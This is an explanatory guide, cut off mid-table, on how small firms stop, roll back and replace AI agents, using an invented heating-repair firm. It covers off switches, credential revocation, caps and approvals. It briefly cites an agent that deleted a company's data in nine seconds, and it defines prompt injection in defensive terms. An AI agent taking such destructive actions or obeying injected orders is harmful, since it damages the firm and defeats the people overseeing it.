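# Stopping, rolling back and replacing AI agents in small firms

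## What a small firm controls when it runs an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to choose and carry out actions through connected tools. It might send an email, book a visit or issue a refund. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can do harm without a person acting on a bad answer. A firm that uses one therefore needs ways to stop it, fix it, undo its actions and get the work done without it.

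Researchers disagree about which systems count as AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, sets conditions for inclusion instead of defining the term. A system must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool uses of its own choosing, change things in other systems, and handle loosely worded instructions. The Index also leaves out products that serve a single field, which would exclude most of the software a plumber or a dentist buys. A looser definition is more useful to a small firm, which has an agent to control if a model picks the action and the software performs it.

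A firm that uses an agent in its business is the deployer. It usually made none of the agent's parts, and what it can do when something goes wrong depends on which parts it can access.

### Small firms and their use of AI

For the purpose of controlling AI agents, a small firm is defined more by who is available to control them than by its headcount. A small firm has no security team, and only one or two people have administrator access, often the owner and whoever runs the office. The firm buys on the vendor's standard contract and lacks the leverage to change its terms.

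Between a fifth and a quarter of U.S. firms with fewer than twenty employees now use AI in some form. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026. The rate varied little among firms with fewer than twenty employees, at 23.3% for those with one to four, 21.1% for five to nine and 22.1% for ten to nineteen, compared with 40.7% for firms with 250 or more. The rate for the smallest firms has risen slightly since May, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported a figure under 20% for firms with four or fewer employees.

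British figures are higher. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. In construction, the industry group nearest to the building trades, the share was 13%. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) summarises a separate government telephone survey of 3,503 businesses, which found that 32% of businesses across all sizes used AI, double the share the year before. Only 14% of businesses rated their AI tools as highly or critically important.

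None of these figures separates running agents from using a chatbot to tidy letters, and most of the use is probably closer to tidying letters. The nearest thing to a count of agents is in a consultancy's report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). It found that 22% of respondents from smaller organisations were scaling up agents, the same share as a year earlier. "Smaller" includes organisations with up to $1 billion in annual revenue, so the figure is weak evidence about a firm of twelve people.

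### A running example

Consider an invented firm of twelve people that repairs heating systems. Ten work in the field or run the business and two staff the office. The firm has three agents, and these too are made up:

- A packaged phone agent, which the firm rents as a finished service, takes 45 calls a day and books visits.
- An email agent handles 120 messages a day, around the clock, and may refund a customer up to $200 per message. The office manager put it together in an agent builder, a hosted product in which people assemble an agent from menus, diagrams or plain-language instructions.
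- A script drafts 15 quotes a day. It sends each job's details to a model, which looks up parts and past jobs and writes a draft that somebody in the office checks.

This firm is adventurous for its trade, but nothing on the list requires a technical department. The firm has a different set of controls for each agent.

### The layers under an agent

The bottom layer is the model, which its maker trains, runs, alters and can withdraw. The heating firm can do none of these things. Buying from several vendors reduces this dependence less than it seems to. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The firm's phone agent and email agent may come from unrelated companies and still fail on the same morning because one model provider has an outage.

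The model API is the paid connection through which a firm's software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. Only the quote script uses a connection that belongs to the firm. The firm can cut the script off from the model by revoking the key that authorises its requests. If the provider offers pinned versions, which are fixed and dated, the firm can also choose one so that the script does not move to a newer version unannounced. The provider can still close the account or retire the version. It also sets the terms for the logs it keeps, and the firm's own records contain only what the script's author chose to save.

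The product that turns a model into an agent sits above the API. For the email agent, this product is the builder, and the firm shares control with the vendor. In OpenAI's builder, for example, staff describe a job in ordinary language and the software turns the description into an agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the agent runs on OpenAI's computers and can keep working while everybody is away. The firm writes the instructions and picks the tools. It can also republish an earlier version, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, but deleting an agent is permanent.

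Records of what an agent has done are patchier. The builder's analytics show how many runs an agent has had and how many people used it. If the firm's own software starts a run through the API, it gets back no run number and cannot retrieve the agent's answer through the API. In its announcement, OpenAI lists fuller records of every run and an administrator's power to suspend an agent under enterprise governance, but does not say whether Business plan customers get them. A small firm should find out before it needs either one.

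Other products vary at least as much. In Staufer and colleagues' Index, 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none documented even though their agents run unattended, including the business tools HubSpot Breeze and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The Index is based on public documents up to the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test the products. Some products may therefore have undocumented controls, and vendors may have added others since. Still, an owner trying to stop an agent has to rely on the same documents.

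A small firm has the most control over an agent's credentials, which are the keys, tokens and logins that let it act in other systems. The firm issued them and can normally withdraw them without asking the agent's vendor. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), advice from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, bases its "kill switch" on this idea. The switch is a control outside the model's reasoning that immediately removes the agent's access to databases, workflows and APIs. The advice refers readers to online instructions for building one, which is little help to a firm with no technical staff.

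OpenAI recommends giving an agent its own login, called a service account, rather than a person's. If the office manager lends the email agent her login, the agent can do whatever she can, and the mailbox's history may not show which of them sent a message.

The business systems are the mailbox, the calendar, the payment service and the job records. Each has its own vendor, but the firm sets the permissions and can usually see the history. These systems are also the best place to set limits. A $200 refund ceiling in the payment service, if the service offers one, applies whatever the model does, whereas the model may misapply a ceiling that exists only in the agent's instructions. Some builders also let the firm restrict the agent's connection to a system. In OpenAI's, for instance, the firm can allow the agent to email only addresses at one domain. The payment service's ledger is also a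 better record of refunds than the agent's own account. For files and company data, ICAEW advises backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot reach.

Staff can watch the agent, approve its actions and take over from it, provided somebody knows that this is their job. ICAEW wants a named person responsible for each agent's access, safeguards and actions. Customers are the only part of the arrangement the firm cannot control, and they keep any emails and money the agent sends them. They may not know that a machine wrote to them, since 21 of the 30 products in the Index had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer.

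Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made in an agent builder as a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect how the model behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users who lack the practical means to do it. This could easily happen to a twelve-person firm on a standard contract.

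### Three ways of deploying

The heating firm's agents are examples of the three options a small business has. With each column from left to right in the table, the firm has less control and needs less skill.

| | Code that calls a model API | Agent made in a builder | Packaged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the heating firm | Quote script | Email agent | Phone agent |
| Skill needed | Some programming | Clear instructions, care with settings | Filling in a form |
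| Who picks the model | The firm | The firm from a list, or the builder | The vendor |
| Who can change the agent | The firm | The firm, within the builder's options | The vendor, apart from a few settings |
| How the firm stops it | Ends the script, revokes the key | Uses the builder's controls, revokes credentials | Diverts the calls, revokes access, cancels |
| Earlier versions | Whatever the firm saved | The builder's version history, if any | The vendor's, if any |
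| Records of its work | Whatever the script saves | Whatever the builder shows | Whatever the vendor shares |

The left-hand column lists the controls a firm could have, which are often more than it does have. Frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for agents, supply some of them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the framework LangGraph saves checkpoints as the agent works, can interrupt it before or after a step, and can replay a run. The deployer must still add rules about who may authorise what, a record of where the agent's data came from, and spending limits beyond a cap on the number of steps.

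Writing code has become easier. Nearly a third of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisations had passed over at least one software purchase because they could build the software themselves with coding agents. These agents narrow the difference in skill in building software, but they help less when a script goes wrong and the only person who knew where it runs has left.

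At the other end, the firm gives up nearly all control so that it doesn't have to manage the agent. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such product, open to eligible American online sellers and service firms. The business supplies its product details, and the agent uses them to answer customers inside ChatGPT. OpenAI sets the rules of conduct, including that the agent must disclose that it is an AI and keep prices accurate. Businesses can see how often ChatGPT mentions them and the common topics of those conversations, but OpenAI says it does not share users' chats with them. This arrangement may suit a shop with three products well. The heating firm's phone agent books engineers into people's homes, so its mistakes are more serious and the firm has more reason to want the records.

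### Stopping, rolling back, undoing, replacing and falling back

People say "turn it off" or "put it back" and mean several different things, which call for different preparation.

Stopping an agent means ending its ability to act, including tasks already running or waiting in a queue. Closing the browser tab does not stop an agent that runs on a vendor's computers. Version rollback returns the agent itself (its model, instructions, tools and memory) to an earlier working state. Undoing effects means reversing or compensating for what the agent has already done, such as by recovering a refund or apologising for a missed visit. Replacement moves the work to a different model or product, either by choice or because a vendor has closed the old one. A manual fallback is a prepared way for people to do the work while the agent is off. The staff who take over need to know the rules for that work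 beforehand, such as those for refunds.

A firm can do one of these well and still be unable to do another. Suppose the office manager shortens the email agent's instructions at six on a Friday evening and accidentally deletes the line that says a call-out fee is refundable only if the engineer failed to turn up. In OpenAI's builder, actions that change something in a connected app require approval by default, but she turned that off months ago because nobody is awake to approve refunds at night. The agent handles five messages an hour, so by eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later, it has dealt with 310. If one in ten led to a mistaken refund of $90, the firm has paid out $2,790. The most it could have paid out, at the full $200 for every message, is $62,000.

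She spots the problem, opens the version history and republishes Thursday's version. The rollback takes a few minutes and works, but it doesn't recover the money from the 31 customers who have it. To get it back, she must match the payment service's ledger against the emails, separate the mistaken refunds from the proper ones, and ask people to return sums that the firm told them in writing they were owed. Some will refuse, and the firm may decide that $90 isn't worth the goodwill it would lose by asking. The rollback may not have stopped the agent either, because a run that began under Friday's instructions may still be following them.

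The phone agent would present the opposite problem. If its vendor changed it overnight and it began quoting the wrong call-out charge, the office could redirect the phone number to its own desk and answer the calls itself, about one every eleven minutes at 45 calls per eight-hour day. But it could not restore the version that worked on Thursday, because that version, if anyone kept it, belongs to the vendor.

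## How to stop an agent

At eight one morning the heating firm's office manager opens the payment ledger and finds refunds that make no sense. She has to end the email agent's ability to act before she works out what went wrong, and that takes seven steps:

1. Pause or unpublish the agent in its builder.
2. Turn off every schedule and trigger that could start it again.
3. Cancel the tasks that are running or waiting in a queue.
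4. Revoke the agent's credentials in each connected system, starting with the one that moves money.
5. Close or redirect the channel through which customers reach the agent.
6. Save the logs, the instructions and the settings.
7. Check in the connected systems that nothing is still acting.

The pause comes first because it is quick and easy to reverse. Revoking credentials is more dependable but takes longer to undo, so it comes later, at step 4. If the builder won't load or she can't find the pause button, she should go straight to step 4 and then return to the other steps.

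No step involves deleting the agent, because deletion can destroy evidence of what it did. Zapier, which links business apps and includes an agent builder, deletes an agent's activity records along with the agent.

Someone also needs the access to take these steps. The British government's instructions for its own chatbot, *Turning GOV.UK Chat off* (2026), begin with the two permissions needed to reach the switch and how to get them. They then list which users a shutdown would affect, and require the person who turns the chatbot off to record the reason. A twelve-person firm could fit its own version on one page, including the names of two people with administrator access.

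Stopping an agent often requires more than an ordinary staff login. In the helpdesk product HappyFox, only account administrators can disable an agent by default, according to the company's *How to Enable or Disable an AI Agent*. If the owner is the only administrator and is on a flight, the agent keeps working until he lands. In less extreme cases, a phone app can shorten the wait. Jotform's *How to Disable or Enable AI Agents* (2025) describes an app with a disable option for each agent.

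### What an off switch leaves running

The off switch in an agent builder usually prevents new work but may not stop work in progress. In Gumloop, for example, users can switch an agent off without deleting it by deactivating all its triggers. According to Gumloop's *Stop a scheduled trigger*, a run already under way continues until someone cancels it in the run history.

LiveAgent, another helpdesk product, does not let customers cancel a run in progress from the control panel, according to its *Can I stop or cancel an AI agent run*. If the model provider temporarily limits requests, the run pauses and later resumes by itself, so an agent that seems to have stopped may only be paused.

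Queued work should be checked before anyone switches the agent back on. HappyFox holds a disabled agent's queued actions and resumes them as soon as somebody enables it again. If the email agent worked this way, the office manager could correct its instructions, turn it on and immediately send out a batch of refunds left over from the night before. Zapier's ordinary automations, known as Zaps, can lose delayed work instead. According to Zapier's help pages, as quoted in an answer in the forum thread *Will Zaps resume normally after being turned off and on*, if a delayed step falls due while the Zap is off, the steps after it never run, so a customer who should have had a reminder on the sixth day doesn't get one.

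An agent made in OpenAI's builder can start when a person opens it in ChatGPT, when a scheduled time arrives, when a message arrives in a Slack channel, or when the firm's own software calls it through the API. To stop the agent, the office manager has to close each route the firm uses. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), which covers the Enterprise and Edu plans, describes a central console where administrators can unpublish an agent. On a Business plan, she can make the agent private, remove it from its schedule and channels, and turn its approval requirement back on. These changes to the live agent are not saved until she presses Update. Neither the overview nor OpenAI's help page explains what happens to a run in progress. Runs that start through the API join a queue, and the firm would struggle to identify the one it wants to cancel because it never receives a run number.

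People also edit an agent and assume they have stopped it. In n8n, a tool for building automated workflows and agents, the published version keeps running while somebody works on a new one. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop n8n's agents, but n8n now describes an Unpublish command for workflows, in a menu behind three dots. Removing the schedule does not unpublish a workflow. In the n8n forum post *(v2.4.6) Schedule Trigger did not auto unpublish when deactivated/deleted*, the user lamanrasmi reported switching off the schedule and finding that the live workflow still ran. Another member replied that this was expected because the change had affected only the draft.

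Zapier's agents also have drafts, which staff must use because they cannot edit a published agent directly. The live version keeps running until they publish a new one, according to Zapier's *Publish and manage agent versions*. The page lists two statuses, published and not yet published, but no paused status. Zapier's *Understand your agent's statuses* shows that a user can cancel an individual task. To stop the whole agent, the firm could publish a version with no tools or delete the app connections the agent depends on.

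Pausing a packaged phone agent may not stop it from answering calls. According to Azumo's *Troubleshooting*, the company's AI receptionist still picks up when paused, and takes messages for everyone instead of putting calls through. That may be convenient during a lunch break, but it's a poor way to silence an agent that is giving callers wrong information.

The firm can nearly always stop calls from reaching the agent by ending call forwarding at the phone company. *Pausing AI Receptionist*, Egan's help page for the booking software Boulevard, lists this as a separate step after the pause and gives the codes. On most of the American landlines listed, the code is *73. It works even if the receptionist's vendor is offline, though somebody in the office then has to answer. The vendor may still count the agent as active. In the messaging product Superchat, an agent that no longer receives calls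 counts towards the customer's plan limit until somebody deletes its number, according to Seidel's *How to deactivate your Voice AI Agent*.

Some controls are available only to the vendor's support staff. Azumo's team handles phone numbers and cancellations, and it can pause a whole account at the billing level, which is separate from the customer's own pause button. Cancelling before changing the firm's call forwarding is risky, because Azumo releases the agent's phone number and calls still forwarded to it will not get through. At the answering service Abby, a customer who wants people to answer by day and the AI by night has to submit a ticket, but can get a similar result by setting forwarding hours with the phone company, according to Abby's *Managing AI call coverage*. A ticket may be fine for planned changes, but an owner cannot rely on one for an urgent change while customers are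 calling.

### Revoking the agent's credentials

An agent on a vendor's computers can act in the firm's mailbox or payment service only by sending it requests. Each request carries a token or key, and the receiving system accepts or rejects the request. If the firm withdraws the token at the mailbox, the agent's requests to the mailbox fail, whether or not the vendor's console is working and whether the agent is paused, published or halfway through a task.

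Revoking an agent's credentials matters most when the builder's own controls seem to have failed. In the forum thread *Workflow can't turn off / stop executing*, an n8n user reported that an email workflow kept marking incoming messages as read after the user had turned it off, removed its triggers and finally deleted it. By then its runs no longer appeared in the console. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been mundane, but the workflow could not have changed the messages without a valid mailbox credential.

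The steps depend on the email provider. Google says the owner of a Google account can remove a third party's access at any time. Changing the password also stops the agent's access to email, because it cancels the tokens that let other applications into the mailbox, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. If the agent was using the office manager's login, the mail app on her phone also stops syncing until she signs in again.

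To disable a Microsoft account, an administrator opens the user's page in the admin centre, clears "Account enabled", saves the change and selects "Revoke sessions" (Microsoft, 2026). The agent may still have access for a while, because Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default and an application that already holds one can usually keep using it until it expires. Some applications support a faster cut-off. Others create their own session after the Microsoft login, which Microsoft cannot directly revoke, so the firm has to end it in the application.

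Withdrawing an agent's access can also involve a short delay. Many business apps give agents access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how software can request the withdrawal of a token, the credential that grants this access. The final draft requires the withdrawal to be immediate but allows for the possibility that some servers may not receive the update at once.

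Agents made in Microsoft's recent tools have identities separate from any employee's. An administrator can disable a single agent's identity or set a policy that blocks every agent in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. The policy requires an additional licence, and Microsoft recommends running it first in a mode that only reports what it would block. A firm that wants this option should therefore set it up before an emergency.

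The quote script uses a different kind of credential, a model API key. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, advises giving each agent its own key and revoking that key on the provider's platform. With separate keys, the firm can see which agent is running up charges and cut it off without disabling the others.

Revoking a credential breaks everything else that uses it. If the email agent issues refunds with the same key that the firm's website uses to take card payments, revoking that key also shuts down the checkout. Zapier shows how many Zaps use each connection. The office manager should check that number before deleting a connection, because she will have to give every affected step a new one afterwards. Zapier also holds runs when a Zap's owner loses access to a connection. The owner can replay them once access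 returns, according to Zapier's *How to troubleshoot held Zap or step runs*. Replaying the email agent's held runs might pay the wrong refunds that the firm was trying to stop.

The agent may also be partway through a job. It could email a customer that $150 is on its way just as the payment service starts rejecting its requests. The firm should therefore cut off the mailbox immediately after the payment service, even if the mailbox seems harmless.

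### Saving records and checking the stop

The office manager should copy the agent's instructions, settings and run history before anybody repairs it. In an interview with IT Brew, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommended deactivating an agent without fully removing it and archiving its prompts, reference articles and safeguards. He also recommended reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity before deactivating it. That review is useful for a planned retirement, but if the agent is losing the firm money, the firm should stop it first and read the history later.

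Some records of an agent's actions arrive late, and some are later deleted. The detailed logs that OpenAI offers to eligible customers cover windows of roughly ten minutes. Nearly all events appear within half an hour, so a copy made immediately after the stop may lack the agent's final actions. Azumo deletes call recordings after 60 days but keeps the transcripts and summaries.

Those transcripts show that an agent can stop while the vendor still holds the firm's data. Removing a service's access to a Google account does not oblige the service to delete data it has already received, and Google directs users to ask the service to do so. The AI features that vendors add to ordinary office software can be harder to switch off completely. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* points out that a setting may hide an assistant from staff while the software still processes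 or stores their information. When Google gave its Gemini assistant default access to customers' mail, files, chats and calendars in April 2026, the feature arrived within one to three days of the announcement, while turning off an individual data source could take up to 48 hours.

The last step is to confirm, without relying on the console, that the agent has stopped. Administrators of Microsoft's Copilot Studio can quarantine an agent, which leaves it visible but unusable. If they try this on an older "classic" chatbot, the system reports success but the chatbot remains available, according to Microsoft. In Notion, a workplace app with its own agents, an administrator's request to disable an agent fails if the agent is already paused because credits ran out, according to Notion's *Update agent status*. The agent might then start again when somebody buys more credits.

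To check that the agent has stopped, the heating firm can simply email it from a private address and ring the phone line. The office manager should then watch the mailbox's sent folder and the payment ledger for a little over an hour, long enough for an ordinary Microsoft token to expire. At five messages an hour, ten minutes without one is weak evidence that the agent has stopped.

### Full stop, one task or one permission

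A firm often doesn't need to stop an agent completely. It can instead pause a single task, or leave the agent running and take away one thing it can do.

| | Full stop | Pause of one task | Removal of one permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends | All of the agent's work | One conversation, campaign or job | One kind of action, for every customer |
| When it fits | Nobody knows the cause, or an outsider may be steering the agent | The trouble is confined to one customer or event | One action is going wrong and the other work is sound |
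| At the heating firm | Staff answer 120 emails a day | The office manager takes over one complaint | The agent answers emails but cannot pay refunds |
| Main drawback | Work piles up | The same fault may exist elsewhere | The agent may still promise what it cannot do |

A firm can pause an agent on one task only if the product has a switch for it. Breakthrough sells clinics a packaged agent that they can turn off for a single event or contact, according to the company's *AI Conversion Agent (AICA)*. The support product Intercom may be less flexible. In the forum post *Automatically stop Fin when a conversation is assigned to an agent*, a customer complained that Intercom's AI, Fin, reliably left a conversation only after a staff member replied. The customer wanted to stop it from a phone without writing anything.

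Removing a permission is probably the best response to the refund fault once the office manager is sure that refunds are the only problem. At eight in the morning, she can't tell from the ledger alone whether the refund rule is wrong or the agent is misreading every email it receives. She should stop the agent completely, read a sample of its replies, and then consider letting it answer emails without access to the payment service. She would also need to change its instructions, or it would go on telling customers to expect money.

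### What a slow stop costs

The number of wrong actions depends on how fast the agent works, how often it is wrong and how long it continues:

wrong actions = rate × (time to notice + time to reach someone with access + time for the stop to take effect) × error share

Suppose the email agent handles its usual five messages an hour and wrongly issues a refund for one in four. The fault begins at six in the evening, and the office manager notices it 14 hours later. It takes another hour to reach someone with access and for the stop to take effect. By then the agent has made 5 × 15 × 0.25 = 18.75, or about 19, wrong refunds. At a maximum of $200 each, the firm has lost up to about $3,800.

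Nearly all of that loss comes from the time she took to notice the problem. A switch that worked the instant she saw the ledger would have saved one hour, or one or two refunds worth about $250. If she had noticed after two hours and still taken an hour to stop the agent, the firm would have lost up to $800 on about four wrong refunds. TechTarget's guide to kill switches recommends that they act in fractions of a second, since agents work at computer speed. This makes sense for software that sends thousands of requests a minute, but at the email agent's pace, each second of delay costs the firm about seven cents.

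Suppose the payment service refuses to refund more than $1,000 a day. At worst the agent gives away $250 an hour, so it reaches the cap after four hours and the loss stops at $1,000. But this fault spans midnight, when the allowance resets, so the loss can reach $2,000. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this reset, if the payment service has one. Genuine refunds also count towards the cap, so some customers who are owed money will have to wait. The cap doesn't stop the emails either, so people may hold written promises of refunds that the payment service refused.

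### Limits set beforehand

Limits matter more than a fast off switch when nobody is watching the agent, such as at night or over a weekend, or when one action could do serious damage before anyone could react. One agent deleted a company's data in nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to log in and stop it. In such a case, the useful control is withholding the permission from the start. ICAEW gives the example of an agent that summarises and routes emails, which does not need to write to a database or delete from it. The heating firm's quote script could likewise be allowed to read past jobs but not change them.

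A fast switch is more useful when someone is there to use it and the harm can't be caught by a limit. If the phone agent began telling callers that a smell of gas could wait until Monday, a spending cap would not stop it, and the office would have only minutes to divert the line before the next call.

The automatic limits in agent products often don't measure the harm the firm is worried about. Zapier turns off a Zap if 95% of its runs end in errors and it has run more than 20 times in the past week. Customers on its Team plan get 24 hours' grace first. A wrong refund that goes through doesn't count as an error. Notion pauses agents that reach limits on credits, runs or failures. In April 2026 OpenAI offered spending limits for a workspace or a role, but not for an individual agent. Those limits apply to the cost of running agents, so an agent could give away $3,800 while using very little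 computing.

If the connection limits in OpenAI's builder cover the payment app, the firm could also use them to block any single refund above a chosen amount. The builder writes the rule from a plain-language description, so someone should test it by requesting a refund one dollar over the limit. The rule would not limit the total refunded, since the agent could still make any number of smaller refunds.

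With an approval step, the agent prepares the refund and a person releases it. This could have prevented the whole loss, but it uses staff time every day, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 12 of the 120 daily messages normally lead to a refund, that checking one takes two minutes, and that office time costs $25 an hour. Approving every refund then takes 24 minutes a day and costs $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is about the cost of one bad night without a cap. With the $1,000 cap in place, approvals would have to prevent nearly two bad nights a year to pay for themselves. Checking all 120 replies at the same speed would take four hours a day, enough time for staff to write many of them themselves.

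Approvals also make a fault easier to spot. On an ordinary morning the office manager would find about seven refunds waiting from the previous 14 hours. After the faulty night she would find about 24, and the length of the list should worry her before she opens any. But approvals depend on her reading the requests, and someone who has approved several hundred correct refunds in a row may approve the next one without looking.

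A cap costs almost nothing to run, so the heating firm should set that first and then require approval only for refunds over $100. If three of the twelve daily refunds are that large, checking them would take six minutes a day and cost about $900 a year. Even without the cap, this would halve the most the firm could lose in the same 15 hours, to about $1,900. Customers with larger claims would wait until the office opened, which after a Friday evening means Monday. The office manager turned approvals off to avoid that wait, but with the $100 threshold it would affect only a quarter of refunds.

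## Going back to an earlier version of the agent

Once the email agent has stopped, the office manager can try to return it to a version that worked. After her mistaken edit on Friday evening, republishing Thursday's version was enough because only the instructions had changed. But an agent has several other parts, and some change without anyone at the firm touching them.

### What makes up a version

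*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompt, memory and tools, plus the logic that coordinates them and the rules that constrain them. Changing any of these can change what the agent does, even if the model stays the same. A small firm should also count the documents its agent reads and the current release of the product it runs in as part of the configuration.

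| Part | In the email agent | What can change it | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model behind the builder | The provider updates, redirects or retires it | Its exact name and the date |
| Instructions | Refund rules, tone of replies | Staff edit them | The full text |
| Tool settings | Connected apps, approvals, limits | Staff edit them, or the vendor changes a tool | Screenshots or an export |
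| Connected data | Price list, call-out terms | The office updates it | A dated copy |
| Memory | Notes about customers and past cases | The agent adds to it | An export, if the product offers one |
| Product release | The builder's own software | The vendor updates it | The date, since the firm cannot restore it |

Restoring only the instructions leaves the other five parts as they are. Suppose the email agent saved a note in its memory over the faulty weekend saying that call-out fees are refundable. Thursday's instructions would contradict the note, and the agent might follow either. Some products keep a separate history for memory. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud added a page in November 2026 where developers can inspect earlier revisions of memories in Memory Bank, its store for what agents remember. Anyone rolling back an agent that uses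 Memory Bank has to check the history of its memory as well as that of its instructions.

Vendors also change the tools their agents use. In September 2026 Google replaced the May version of Antigravity, a general-purpose agent that developers can build on, and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later. The new version renamed the file tools and the inputs they require. Developers who ran those tools on their own computers had to adapt their software, and restoring the previous month's copy of that software would have brought back the old names.

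A model can change while keeping the same name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. If the heating firm's quote script used one of these models to read photographs of boilers, its drafts may have changed that day even though nobody had edited the script. Although the change was an improvement, the firm would still have needed to know about it when comparing this week's quotes with last week's.

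### How to restore a version

The work starts while the agent is behaving well:

1. Record a known good state, covering all six parts.
2. Save it outside the vendor's product.
3. When something goes wrong, restore the parts together.
4. Run fixed test cases before customers can reach the agent again.

The second step protects the firm if the vendor shuts down the feature that stored the firm's copy. OpenAI used to let developers save reusable prompts and sets of test cases in its dashboard. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in June 2026 that both features would shut down on November 30 and told developers to move their prompts into their own code. For the heating firm, a dated folder on its own drive is enough, as long as it holds the instructions as plain text, screenshots of every settings page, the price list, and the test emails with the right answers.

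At the third step, the newest saved version may not be the right one. If a fault went unnoticed for a month, the last four copies may all contain it, so each copy needs a note of when it last passed the tests. Restoring a version doesn't restore credentials that the office manager revoked during the stop, so she will have to issue new ones. She should also clear any queued refunds before she switches the agent back on.

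Thirty test emails would be a reasonable set for the email agent. If they are a random sample of real messages and a fault affects one message in ten, the chance that the fault goes unseen is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With only ten test emails, it would be 35%. A fault that affects one message in a hundred would go unseen in a set of thirty about three times in four.

The office manager can improve these odds by choosing some cases on purpose. In one, a customer should ask for a call-out fee back even though the engineer turned up, since she deleted the rule that covers this. In another, a customer could ask for more than $200, and in a third, a customer could report a smell of gas. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so she should run the most important cases several times. She should also use the payment service's test mode or leave the refund permission off. Otherwise,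 the agent may pay out real money during the tests. At two minutes an email, one pass takes an hour and costs $25 of office time.

Fixed cases work well for checking that an old version behaves as it used to, but less well for judging a new one, because whoever adjusts the agent until it passes has fitted it to those thirty emails. Lonkar recommends freezing the new version before testing it on cases that nobody used to build it, then releasing it to a limited share of the work before adopting it fully. His argument is statistical, supported by a simulation, and he has not tried it on a working agent, but both precautions take little effort. The heating firm could use last week's emails as the fresh cases, then require approval for every refund on the first day.

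### Pinned versions and names that move

A script that calls a model has to specify the model by name. OpenAI calls its pinned versions snapshots, and describes them as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. For example, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is the snapshot from August 7, 2025. Other names point to the newest model and are updated when a newer one comes out. OpenAI introduced one of these, "chat-latest", in May 2026 and had moved it to a newer model three times by early October. OpenAI recommends that firms use other models instead of "chat-latest" for live work.

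A short name without "latest" in it can be confusing. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer whose product ran on the dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the short name, "gpt-5-mini", would still work after that version was retired. Another member replied that the short name only pointed to the dated model. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic also retired the short name for Claude Opus 4.5 along with the dated one.

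A version number doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it announced that requests for 3.7 Flash were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Its changelog had given no earlier warning. A script that named 3.7 Flash kept running, but on a different model.

Firms pin a model so that they can decide when the agent changes and test the change first. In the Google forum post *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer explained that its system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even a small change in the output put the whole system at risk. However, the customer had built on a preview model, the type providers withdraw soonest. Pinning also makes faults easier to trace. If the email agent starts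 misreading refund requests and its model hasn't changed, the office manager can look first at the instructions and the price list.

A firm that pins its agent to one model version gives up improvements, including safety features that providers add only to newer models. For models that operate a computer, Google offers an optional check for prompt injection, an attack that uses text on a web page or in a message to give the agent orders. The check works only with Gemini 3.5 Flash or later, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. An agent that reads email from strangers is exposed to the same kind of attack, and newer models may resist it better even without a separate check.

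Pinning also creates a deadline, because a script that names a specific model stops working on the date the provider retires that model. A script that follows the newest model keeps running, which is an advantage for a firm where nobody reads the provider's emails.

Whether a sudden failure or a silent change is worse depends on what the agent can do unsupervised. The email agent can pay out money at three in the morning, so a sudden failure is better. It leaves the office 120 emails a day to answer, but people notice it quickly. The heating firm should pin that agent's model if the builder allows it. The quote script could follow the newest model at little risk because somebody in the office checks every draft, but the office should know when the model changes. Google won't always warn them. It emails developers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, but Tech Dev Notes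 recorded a clarification in July 2026 that this promise covers only breaking changes, which could stop existing software from working. A change in how the model words a quote probably wouldn't count.

### How much notice providers give

A pinned version lasts until the provider retires it. The providers' published policies differ a good deal.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | A recent case |
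|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: November 10, 2026 to February 10, 2027 |
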